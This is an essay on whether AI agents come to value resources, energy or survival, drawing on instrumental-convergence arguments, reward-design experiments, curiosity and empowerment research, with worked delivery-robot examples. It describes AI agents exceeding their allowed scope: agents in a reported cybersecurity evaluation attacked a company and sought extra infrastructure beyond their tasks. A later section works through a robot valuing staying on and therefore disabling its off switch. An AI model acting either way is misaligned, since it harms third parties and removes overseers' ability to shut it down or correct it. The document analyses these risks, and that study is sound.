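Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the will to survive because evolution gave humans both. Machines didn't evolve, so they will have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. This is a good reason to doubt that a capable system will value its own existence as an end. It is a weaker argument against Omohundro's chess robot, which also has no survival instinct and protects itself only so that it can play chess. Russell made this point in a public exchange with them the same year. LeCun answered that nobody clever enough to build a very powerful machine would give it such an objective without safeguards. That answer relies on designers to prevent the behaviour and doesn't show that the objective wouldn't produce it.

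Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that AI systems don't need to want anything. Developers select them for doing tasks well, whereas evolution selected animals for surviving and reproducing. He also points out that people can divide large projects into limited tasks, each with its own budget and end point. A translation service has no reason to protect its resources once it has finished its page. This seems right about the service, but something still has to divide up the project and set the budgets. If an AI system does this for a year-long project, it has reason to keep its resources from running out until the project ends.

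In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether it is rational to pursue resources just because they would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

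Gallow then tests the claim formally by representing an agent's desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world could turn out. He picks the function at random and asks whether a rational agent is more likely than chance to choose a given option. Whenever two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each, so saving a resource can't be the rational choice for every goal. He does find that rational agents lean towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards options that give them more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.) He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

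Random desires are a poor model of a delivery robot, though, because we know its goal and that carrying parcels uses charge. Gallow allows that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do it, but he sets this aside. A charged battery also gives a robot more choices later, so the bias he finds may often favour recharging. His results count against a law that covers every possible mind, but how much a particular robot should save still depends on its jobs and its battery.

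Some evidence now comes from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said that the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, and that in their written reasoning they often described it as a general capability that might be helpful. This wasn't part of their tasks. However, language models learn from human writing, which is full of people gathering resources, and then from further training, where having more access may often have helped. So the agents may have been following a learned habit as much as working out what would serve their goal.

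### Telling the two kinds of concern apart

Suppose the delivery robot has 3 units of charge and one job left, which is worth 10 points and will use all 3 units. A technician will replace the battery afterwards. If the robot's only goal is delivery, it does the job, since it has no other use for the charge. If it also loses *w* points for every unit it uses, it would gain 10 − 3*w* points, so it does the job only if *w* is below about 3.33.

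When there is more work to come, these agents can be hard to tell apart. Each job in the table uses 3 units.

| Situation | Delivery goal only | Also loses 2 points a unit | Also loses 5 points a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-point job now, a 14-point job later, and charge for one | Waits for the later job | Waits for the later job | Refuses both |
| A 10-point job and nothing afterwards | Delivers | Delivers | Refuses |
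| A 5-point job and nothing afterwards | Delivers | Refuses | Refuses |

To find out whether an agent values a resource for its own sake, we should look at what it does once saving no longer serves the task. The value of the last job also matters, because an agent that loses 2 points for each unit it uses will do the job for 10 points but refuse it for 5. A tester should therefore keep lowering the value until the agent refuses. The value at which it starts refusing, divided by the 3 units the job uses, is *w*.

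The agent also has to know that no more work is coming. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of an urgent 30-point job, keeping the charge is worth 15 points, so it should refuse a 10-point delivery even if it cares only about deliveries.

A tester can also mistake habit for a concern that is part of the robot's reward. A robot that learned its job on long shifts may have learned to value a charged battery, and it may save charge on the last job even though charge was never part of its reward. Repeating the test should help tell the two apart if the robot keeps learning. A habit of saving should fade after enough last jobs, as learned rewards do when they stop leading to other rewards, while a concern that is part of the reward should stay.

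A penalty for using charge can also be part of the assigned goal rather than an extra concern. If the owner pays for electricity and each unit costs her the equivalent of half a point, then *w* = 0.5 reflects her actual cost. The robot should turn down a delivery worth 1 point if the charge for it costs 1.5 points. The disputed case is a robot whose penalty is higher than any cost its owner bears.

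### A robot that can't look ahead

A penalty for using resources can help an agent that plans badly. Suppose a robot gets one job in the morning and one in the evening, but has only enough charge for one. Each job uses 3 units and is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 20 points. The robot learns a job's value when the job comes in, and the battery refills overnight.

A far-sighted robot knows that the evening job will be worth 10 points on average, so it takes the morning job only if that is worth more. A short-sighted robot considers only the job in front of it, so it takes every morning job. If the short-sighted robot is given a dislike of using charge, the best fixed penalty is about 2.22 points per unit, which makes it refuse any job worth less than 6.67 points.

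| Robot | Penalty for using charge | Average points from deliveries per day |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | None | 10 |
| Short-sighted | 2.22 points a unit, all day | 11.85 |
| Short-sighted | 3.33 points a unit in the morning, none in the evening | 12.5 |
| Far-sighted | None | 12.5 |
| Far-sighted | 2.22 points a unit, all day | 11.85 |

With the fixed penalty, the short-sighted robot recovers most of what it loses by not looking ahead. It can't recover everything because it keeps saving charge in the evening, when there is nothing left to save it for. The same penalty makes the far-sighted robot worse off.

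In the middle row, the penalty for using charge equals what that charge is worth at each time of day. With this penalty, the short-sighted robot does as well as the far-sighted one. But someone has to work out those values, and if nobody can, a fixed penalty may be the best substitute available.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg turned this idea into a general problem. Take an agent A with all its limits, including the way it learns. Let R_A be the set of rewards that it could use, P the range of environments it might face, and F the designer's measure of how well a whole life h went. The optimal reward is

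$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Of all possible rewards, the best is the one that gives the agent the highest average score on the designer's measure over many lifetimes in many environments. That measure is itself one of the possible rewards, so the best reward always does at least as well as giving the agent the designer's measure directly, and the question is when it does better.

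*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes the experiment closest to the dispute about scarcity. An agent lived in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The designer scored the agent only on meals eaten, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. The food and water stayed in the same places within a life, but their positions varied between lives.

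They tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a 0.04-point penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. With some rewards, the agent spent much more of its life free of thirst but did badly because it didn't eat often enough.

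The agent got more meals when its reward penalized thirst, although its designer didn't care about thirst. Without the penalty, an agent can still learn that drinking makes eating possible, but it has to learn this afresh in every life. Because this is true in every life, the penalty can give the agent a head start on it and leave it to learn where the water is. As Singh and colleagues note of a similar experiment, this kind of learner would in theory eventually find the best behaviour from a reward for meals alone, but the penalty helps because the agent doesn't live long enough to do that.

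In that experiment, the food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of the 54,000 rewards tried made having a box half open slightly less unpleasant for a hungry agent than its usual situation. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before there was anything in them, and was ready when the food arrived. It then ran back and forth between the boxes, while an agent with the best purely food-based reward mostly waited beside one. Some other rewards led the agent to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it often didn't stop to eat.

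Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, although the designer's measure of success includes neither drinking nor opening boxes. They treat the difference as one of degree. Sex, for example, contributes to evolutionary success more directly than childhood play does, but neither *is* that success. Barto, Singh and Lewis add in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the link between a reward and success can also be more or less complex. On this view, the question of whether a concern for charge is intrinsic has no yes-or-no answer. It is clearer to ask whether the concern is final for the agent, since the reward either includes charge or doesn't.

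### The benefit depends on the limit

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit of an extra reward for variety changes as an agent becomes less limited. They again used the world with a worm in one of three corridors, but this time the agent could always see the worm and could plan between 0 and 9 steps ahead. With no planning, the agent acted at random whatever its reward. With 8 or more steps, it could always see how to reach the worm, and the extra reward didn't help. In between, the extra reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

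When the agent couldn't see the worm from a distance, as in the earlier experiment, it ate 0.075 worms a step over 200,000 steps with its best reward. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked, and planned with that knowledge, ate 0.115 worms a step. Giving the agent better information helped more than improving its reward, though a designer can't always do so.

The agent's model of the world can also be limited. In another experiment, the direct route went through a dark room of two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. It kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.014 worms a step. With the best internal reward, which included a penalty for being in places where its predictions kept failing, the agent walked around the room and ate 0.090 worms a step, almost as many as the best agent that avoided the room. A rounded-off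 version of this reward also worked well in a second world, where a giant fan blew the agent back. So a built-in concern can be useful in more than one environment, at least when the agent has the same weakness in each.

None of these agents received a reward for saving energy or time. The experiments therefore support the general principle more strongly than they support thrift in particular. Their closest example to thrift is thirst. They also all took place in small simulated worlds, where the researchers could try thousands of rewards.

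Sorg and colleagues recommend giving limited agents goals that differ from the designer's, with the difference chosen to suit the limit. This principle is fairly convincing. They conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from such a difference. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels took a similar view of human desires in 2006. They argued that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about the number of its descendants. Real creatures lack that understanding, so natural selection can favor those that also value food and sex.

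According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, searching for a different reward might be especially useful when environments are varied, when they change, or when the agent's life is short.

A designer who only wants the agent to learn faster can achieve this without giving it a lasting concern. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described extra rewards that don't change which behaviour is best. In the simplest case, with no discounting, the agent gains points when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same number when it moves back. For example, if a robot gains 5 points when its charge rises from 30 to 80 per cent and loses 5 when it falls back to 30, it gains nothing overall by repeatedly charging and draining its battery. Without the matching loss, it could collect points that way forever. Randløv and Alstrøm had seen this kind of failure a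 year earlier. Their simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because they rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away.

Extra rewards of this kind lose their influence as the agent learns. That helps if the agent only needs them at the start, as it may with thirst. But such rewards are useless for the agent that couldn't see the worm, which had to keep exploring all its life because its memory never improved. Singh and colleagues therefore think an agent with a lasting limit needs a reward that keeps its influence.

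### What a built-in concern costs

A concern for saving resources that suits one set of conditions can lead to hoarding in another. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation with births and deaths in which agents evolved smaller rewards for movement when food was sparser or periodically changed places. Evolution can make such adjustments over generations, but a robot's fixed penalty stays the same when conditions change. Suppose the owner of the short-sighted robot fits a bigger battery, which holds enough charge for both daily jobs. Without the penalty, the robot would now take every job and average 20 points a day. With the penalty of 2.22 points a unit, which raised its score when it had the smaller battery, it still refuses a third of its jobs and averages 17.8 points, 11 per cent less.

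The robot may also abandon tasks halfway. Suppose it loses 2 points for each unit of charge it uses, and it accepts a 10-point delivery that should take 3 units. After using 2 units, it finds the road closed, and the only other route will take 6 more. It would now lose 12 points to gain 10, so it gives up with the parcel still on board. If it cared only about deliveries and had no other use for the charge, it would take the longer route. The customer is worse off than if the robot had refused the job at the start, because she could then have sent the parcel another way.

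A more serious risk is that an agent will resist being switched off. The coffee robot already has some reason to resist, but only until it has delivered the coffee. If a robot values staying on as an end in itself, it still has a reason to resist after finishing its work.

Such a concern can also undo a proposed safeguard. Russell and his collaborators have shown that a robot may have good reason to let people switch it off if it wants what they want but isn't sure what that is. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to gain its owner 10 points or lose her 10, and knows that she can tell which. If it leaves the switch alone, she will switch it off when the plan is bad, so the robot expects 5 points. If it disables the switch, it expects 0. But if the robot also gets 12 points for staying on, leaving the switch alone is worth 11 points (5 plus an even chance of 12), and disabling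 it is worth 12. The robot then disables the switch, although it cares about its owner's wishes as much as before.

Whether a robot resists being switched off depends heavily on how the designer writes its concern for its battery. A penalty for each unit of charge used gives the robot no reason to stay on, and may even give it a reason to switch off, since it uses very little charge when off. That robot would be easy to switch off, but it would also be hard to get it to leave the depot. A reward for every minute it runs with a well-charged battery gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even on a day with no parcels to deliver.

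## What do agents do when they have no assigned task?

A robot rewarded only for deliveries has no reason to do one thing rather than another on a day with no parcels. Animals are rarely so idle, as Harlow's monkeys showed. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, cites a later study in which monkeys gave up some of their reward for information they couldn't use. Researchers have tried to produce similar behavior in machines with curiosity-type rewards. These agents don't have goal autonomy, but they are useful evidence about scarcity because some of them keep themselves fed even though their reward doesn't depend on food or energy.

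### Rewards for surprise, progress and information

The simplest curiosity-type reward is the error in the agent's own predictions. The agent has a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and what actually happens:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert$$

If the delivery robot turns onto an unfamiliar street and finds a market where its model predicted an empty square, it gets a large reward.

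Learning progress is the amount by which the error shrinks once the model has learned from the experience. Belikov approximates it as

$$r_t = \lVert f_{\text{before}}(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert - \lVert f_{\text{after}}(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

If the market gave an error of 8 and the updated model would give an error of 5, the robot gets a reward of 3.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world:

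$$r_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid o, h)\,\|\,p(z \mid h)\big)$$

Here z is the hidden state, h is what the agent has observed so far and o is the new observation. D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the robot knows that one of two chargers is broken, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one, it gains 1 bit of information by testing either.

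These rewards lead to different behavior when the agent meets pure noise, such as a screen full of static. Static is different every time, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can watch it forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress soon stops watching, since its predictions never improve. Information gain is also low for static, provided that the agent treats it as noise and doesn't count the pattern on the screen as a fact worth knowing. Belikov uses a fair die to show how this can go wrong. If the agent counts the result of each throw as part of the hidden state, it gains about 2.6 bits per throw and can go on throwing the die indefinitely.

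### A robot on a play mat and a study of 54 games

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested learning progress on a real robot in 2007. They put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could hit. The robot divided its experience into regions, kept a separate predictor for each, and mostly chose actions from the region where its predictions were improving fastest. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes this mechanism as pushing a robot towards situations in which it learns fastest. The robot first moved without any pattern, then bit and swung at the air, and later bit the toy it could bite and hit the one it could hit. The researchers had programmed the basic movements but not this order. Because they supplied those movements and the mat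 held only a few toys, the experiment showed only on a small scale that learning progress can put a sequence of skills in order. Oudeyer's group later built robots that set themselves goals and practised the ones on which they were improving.

Yuri Burda and colleagues tested prediction error on a much larger scale in 2018. Their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* covered 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and the agents received no points from the games. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because the agents could have learned from it indirectly that losing was bad. The curious agents still scored more than a random player in most of the Atari games.

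The agents scored well partly because they avoided losing lives. After a death, the game returns to its opening scenes, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well, so dying reduces its reward. Survival was not a goal in itself for these agents, and it was useful only because of how the games restart. If each death had opened a level the agent had never seen, the same reward would have favoured dying.

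Burda and colleagues also put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents then took far longer to learn the way to the goal. One common remedy for noise is to train a second model to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. The features this model learns tend to omit things the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, and the agent calculates its prediction error from those features alone. This remedy doesn't work for a television with a remote control, because the agent's own action changes the picture.

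Later the same year, Burda and others published a version in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed, random neural network applied to each new observation. That output depends only on the observation, so the prediction error falls as scenes become familiar, even when the agent couldn't have known which scene would come next. An agent rewarded for both this error and game points beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do a great deal before earning any points. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 also combined novelty bonuses with game points, and it beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Curiosity helped both agents do an assigned task, which was to score points.

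### Does exploration need a reward for curiosity?

The essayist Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that an agent good enough at a task should explore if exploring is useful for that task. Gwern treats curiosity as an ability like any other, which training will produce if it helps to earn reward and won't produce otherwise.

Suppose the delivery robot is such an agent and knows a route that takes 10 minutes. A street it has never used is equally likely to take 6 minutes or 20, which is 13 on average, so trying it once adds an expected 3 minutes. The robot then has an even chance of saving 4 minutes on every later trip, or 2 minutes a trip on average. It should therefore try the new street only if at least two more trips will follow. Someone who saw it explore early in the day might call it curious. The test for a final concern about charge also works for curiosity. On its last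 trip, this robot would not try a new street, whereas a robot with a strong enough reward for novelty still would.

Gwern's main example is play. A kitten has to practise pouncing because it can't be given a copy of an adult cat's brain, and it would starve if it were still so clumsy as an adult. A robot cat could receive a trained network on the day it was built and would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its particular body. It could also learn from the experience of every other robot cat, from simulation, or from the huge record of people trying things out. At the extreme, a fleet of robots could learn a lot without any of them looking curious. The fleet might explore best if each robot committed to one hypothesis about the world and acted on it until the robot succeeded or was destroyed.

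This is a good argument that an agent can be capable without a reward for curiosity, but it relies on exploration that has already been done, in simulations or in human lives. The agent in the corridors, whose memory never improved, did far better with a lasting reward for variety than with a reward for food alone. Gwern's argument also starts from a reward for some task, so we can't infer from it what an agent without a task would do.

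According to Gwern, animals are curious because each one has a single short life in which to learn and can't inherit what its parents knew. If that is right, a shortage of time explains why curiosity exists, but a kitten can be curious about mice and balls of wool without caring about time.

### Why an agent that wants influence might keep its battery charged

Empowerment, the measure of an agent's influence on what it later observes, doesn't depend on what the agent has yet to learn. Salge and colleagues treat it as a property of the agent's present situation and not of its history. Formally, it is the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the action A and whose output is the next state S′:

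$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

We can think of the agent's choice of action as a message to someone who sees only the resulting state. H is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome. The first term is large when the agent can bring about many different states. The second term, which is subtracted, is large when the agent can't predict which state an action will bring about.

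On a large square grid, the delivery robot can move up, down, left or right. Each move takes it to a different cell, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If its battery is dead, all four commands leave it where it is, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. It is also 0 bits if faulty motors send the robot in a random direction whatever the command. Salge and colleagues add that an agent with no idea where it is has no empowerment either, because it can't predict where any move will take it.

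Looking further ahead gives the robot a reason to recharge before its battery is empty. Suppose it plans two moves, each move uses one unit of charge, and stepping onto the charger refills the battery.

| Situation | Cells it could be in after two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Full battery | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| One unit left, charger in the next cell | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| One unit left, no charger near | 4 | 2 bits |
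| Empty battery | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot may recharge even when its reward depends only on where it could go. Suppose a robot always moves to the position with the most empowerment, has one unit of energy left, and is one cell away from a charger. It will move onto the charger, where it has 3.17 bits of empowerment, because any other move would leave it stranded with none.

Salge and colleagues found the same pattern with a different danger. Their agent lived in a world of blocks modelled on the computer game Minecraft. It could walk, climb one block at a time, and pick up, place or destroy blocks. Before each turn, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from every position it could reach next, counted the different places where they ended, and chose the action that led to the highest count. In one test, a stream of lava cut off most of the world. An agent that stood next to lava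 died and could no longer move. The agent took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. Its reward included no penalty for death, but it avoided dying because a dead agent can't reach any other place.

This kind of prudence extends only as far ahead as the agent plans. In another test, the lava spread slowly from the far corner, and the agents hardly reacted at first because it blocked few of the places within 15 steps. They responded once it came closer, and different runs ended with an island, a cave or a dam. A robot with a draining battery may respond too late. If it looks 15 moves ahead and its charger is 20 moves away, it will notice no loss until it has fewer than 15 units of charge, which is too little to get back. It also needs a correct model of its battery, just as the chess program needed one of its plug.

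Belikov worries that an agent seeking influence may settle for very little. A panel with 64 buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, offers 6 bits of influence at every press, while walking around the grid offers only 2, so the robot has no reason to leave the panel even after it has pressed every button a thousand times. Two agents can do something similar by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each replies predictably. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and thinks no change to the agent's reward is likely to fix it. He suggests that people get hooked on computer games for much the same reason, though they have to stop to eat.

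### Keeping as many futures open as possible

Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona starts from actual variety, whereas empowerment concerns only what the agent could do. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose what they call the maximum occupancy principle. An agent should act so that, over its whole future, it goes through as wide a variety of actions and states as it can. The value of a state s under a policy π is

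$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. α and β are weights. With a negative β, the agent prefers results it can predict, and its behaviour approximates that of an agent seeking empowerment.

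An agent that values only variety should still give some up to reach food, rather than move at random, because a dead agent can only stay where it is, which has zero entropy forever. Suppose that α is 1, β is 0, γ is 0.99, and a living agent always has nine actions to choose from. It then gets a reward of at most ln 9, or about 2.2, at each step. It has enough energy for ten more steps and is ten steps from a food source that would sustain it permanently. If it wanders until it dies, it gets about 21 in total. If it walks straight to the food, it gets nothing on the way and about 199 afterwards.

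Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy, food restored 10, and an agent could store at most 100. They compared three agents over up to 50,000 steps. One maximised the variety of its actions, one was rewarded for food, and one moved at random. To make the comparison fair, they gave the food-seeking agent enough randomness to survive about as long as the variety-seeking one.

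The random agent died before it had seen much of the arena. The food-seeking agent spent most of its time near one source of food. The agent that sought variety built up its energy and travelled through all four rooms. It visited every location unless food supplied very little energy. With only 5 units of energy left, it headed for the food with almost no variation in its path, as if hungry, although it received no reward for eating.

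*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* uses results like this to propose a general account of motivation. A single objective, such as variety, never changes. It gives rise to drives such as thirst, which appear when the objective requires them and fade once the animal has drunk. These drives in turn lead to particular goals, such as walking to one well or another. Food and water are only means to the objective. The review argues that having a single objective also stops a regress, since each goal would otherwise need a higher goal to explain it. Luck and d'Inverno used motivations to stop the same regress, and both accounts face the same difficulty. A researcher chose the objective in every simulation, and the agent can't revise an objective that never changes.

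The four-room agent always knew where to find food. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) studied agents that had to act on their beliefs about where food was. The agents lived on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source filled and emptied at random, and an agent could tell whether a source held food only by going there. The agents that sought variety travelled back and forth between the two sources, and how far they ventured depended on their energy and on how likely they thought they were to find food.

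The study compared the variety-seeking agents with agents that sought empowerment and with agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the states it prefers while reducing its uncertainty. Both comparison groups mostly stayed around one source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave the active inference agents a preference against having no energy and no preference among all other states. The variety-seeking agents kept themselves supplied without that preference. The world was small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy directly, so the study shows what behaviour follows from each objective but leaves open whether an agent could learn that behaviour on a real street.

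### Is survival built in after all?

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, doubts that seeking variety is enough to make an agent try to stay alive. In the simulations, a dead agent stays in one state with one action, so death has zero entropy. Real death raises entropy, because a body that stops maintaining itself falls apart and mixes with its surroundings. So an agent that wanted as much entropy as possible ought to find death attractive. The simulated agents seek food only because the model already separates the agent from the world and measures entropy on the agent's side of that boundary. Kiefer concludes that the agents have a hidden constraint to go on existing as agents.

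The objection is strong when β is positive, because the agent then values unpredictable changes of state, and a decaying body goes through many of them. It is weaker against the four-room experiment, where β was 0 and only the variety of the agent's own actions counted, because a decomposing animal takes no actions. The assumption that the agent "can only stay where it is" is also realistic for a robot with a flat battery.

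Still, Kiefer is right that a love of variety doesn't always lead to survival. Whether it does depends on how the designer measures variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention an alternative that looks almost the same, in which the agent's choices are scored by how far they depart from a default policy, and every departure lowers the score. An agent with that objective doesn't prefer situations with many available actions. Its best possible score is 0, which it earns by following the default. A dead agent has nothing to depart from and also scores 0, so the agent would have no reason to eat. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote likewise have to set the value of every state without energy to zero when they solve their equations. That zero follows from their reward, since an agent with a single action has no variety, but it discourages running out of energy only because every living state is worth more.

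The designer does build in an objective that only a working agent can achieve, and the agent works out from its model of the world that it needs food to achieve it. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, with variety as the goal instead of chess. Kiefer has shown that the agent's goal must be one it could not achieve if it died, but not that the agent must value its survival or its energy as an end.

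### Making it impossible to play for ever

Belikov's proposed test of whether limited energy would get agents away from their toys, published in September 2026, is a simulated environment in which predators chase prey. Each predator has a store of energy that changes as follows:

$$e_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(e_t - c(a_t) + \text{food}_t,\; 0,\; e_{\max}\big)$$

An action a_t uses c(a_t) units, food adds some, and "clip" keeps the total between zero and the maximum. Catching prey brings no reward. Low energy instead makes the body work badly:

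$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e_t)\,a_t + \sigma(e_t)\,\epsilon_t$$

The factor m shrinks the movement as energy falls, and σ sets the amount of random motor noise ε. Belikov suggests setting m to the energy level, with a minimum, and σ to −ln(e/e_max), with a maximum. A hungry predator therefore makes smaller and more erratic movements.

These formulas would very quickly affect an agent that seeks empowerment. For movement in one dimension, with commands of typical size 1, a store with a maximum of 1, and m and σ not yet at their limits, the agent's influence over its next movement is ½ log₂(1 + m²/σ²), by the standard formula for a noisy channel.

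| Energy | Strength of movement (m) | Motor noise (σ) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.1 bits |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.30 bits |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.02 bits |

At half its energy, the predator has already lost nine tenths of the influence it had at 90 per cent, so it has good reason to feed early if it looks far enough ahead. (With a full store, the noise vanishes and the formula gives infinite empowerment, so Belikov requires some noise at all times.) The designer chooses how steeply influence falls as energy drops. Many real robots move almost normally until their batteries are nearly flat, so they would get much less warning.

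Belikov plans to run the environment with a controllable toy, with a source of noise, with prey that evades capture, and with a channel through which predators can communicate. He would record how long agents spend with toys, how much of the space they cover, and how low their energy is when they set off towards prey. One control removes the effect of energy on movement. Another replaces the prey with food that stays still, because an agent might follow prey only for the interest of watching it. These controls are sensible, but Belikov's paper is a proposal with no results yet. He promises to release the code as the work proceeds.

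I would expect the limit on energy to help less with toys than Belikov hopes.

A robot that prefers the panel with 64 buttons would leave it when its energy ran low, eat, and go straight back. Belikov expects a cycle of foraging, playing and returning to base. Hunger would interrupt the habit without giving the robot anything better to do, unless it found something on the way to its food. Competition from other agents might do more to break the habit, though Belikov notes that they could also divide up the toys and leave each other alone.

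Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a position paper, puts scarcity inside the objective instead. The agent's reward is its learning progress r_t minus a charge for each resource it uses:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(r_t - \lambda_O C_O - \lambda_E C_E - \lambda_C C_C - \lambda_M C_M\big)\right]$$

The four amounts C are for observation, energy, computation and memory, and each λ is the penalty per unit. Once this agent has learned everything it can about its surroundings, any further action is penalised and gains it nothing, so it does best to do as little as possible. An agent in the four rooms would instead go on walking and eating. Csaky also suggests that scarcity in the world might make the reward for learning unnecessary, because an agent that can't stop acting, and is penalised for acting and remembering, has to predict well to get by. He says it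 would count against this idea if tighter limits merely made the agent's behaviour collapse. Like Belikov's, his ideas have not yet been tested in experiments.

Belikov's first control would separate the two ways of making energy matter by stopping low energy from weakening or disturbing an agent's movements. An agent that sought only influence would then have no reason to keep its energy store full, and should stop feeding once it had learned this. An agent whose reward included a penalty for low energy would go on feeding. The agents that fed themselves in the four rooms, where energy was scarce, were of the first kind. Their only goal was to keep moving in as many ways as they could.

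## What do agents and robots driven by energy needs do?

The agents in the four rooms ate so that they could keep moving. Rewarding a robot for having the right amount of charge is a more direct way to get it to look after its battery. Researchers have built such agents, in simulation and in hardware, that forage, rest and recharge convincingly, so a need can organise behaviour. But experiments usually don't compare these agents with ones that have the same battery gauge and an ordinary task reward, which is necessary to find out whether an agent does better *because* of the need.

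### Reward as a step towards a set point

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood glucose within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a source of reward. Each internal variable h_i has a set point h_i*, its ideal level. The "drive" D is a distance between the current state H and the set points, and the reward for an outcome K is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

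$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

This puts Hull's idea that reducing a drive rewards an animal into a form that a learning algorithm can use. The exponents n and m control how quickly the drive grows as the animal moves away from its set points.

With one variable, a set point of 100, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. An animal at level 60 has a drive of 40², or 1,600. Ten units of food bring it to 70, where the drive is 900, so the food is worth 700. At level 90 the same food is worth 100, because the drive falls from 100 to 0. At level 100 the food pushes the animal past its set point and is worth −100.

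The formula therefore makes food worth more to an animal that has less of it. It also makes the animal cautious. At level 60, an even chance of 20 units or nothing is worth 600 points on average, which is less than a guaranteed 10 units is worth, so the animal should prefer the guaranteed food.

One need can also lower the value of satisfying another. If n is 4 and m is 2, the figures for a single variable stay the same, but if the animal is also 40 units short of water, the food that was worth 700 points is worth only 427. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

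Unlike the value of charge to the delivery robot, this reward for energy doesn't depend on the work ahead. Gaining ten units at level 60 brings a reward of 700 whether the robot faces a long shift or a technician is on the way with a fresh battery. The formula assigns value to being near the set point, so any connection with the robot's work has to come from outside the formula.

### What the proof shows

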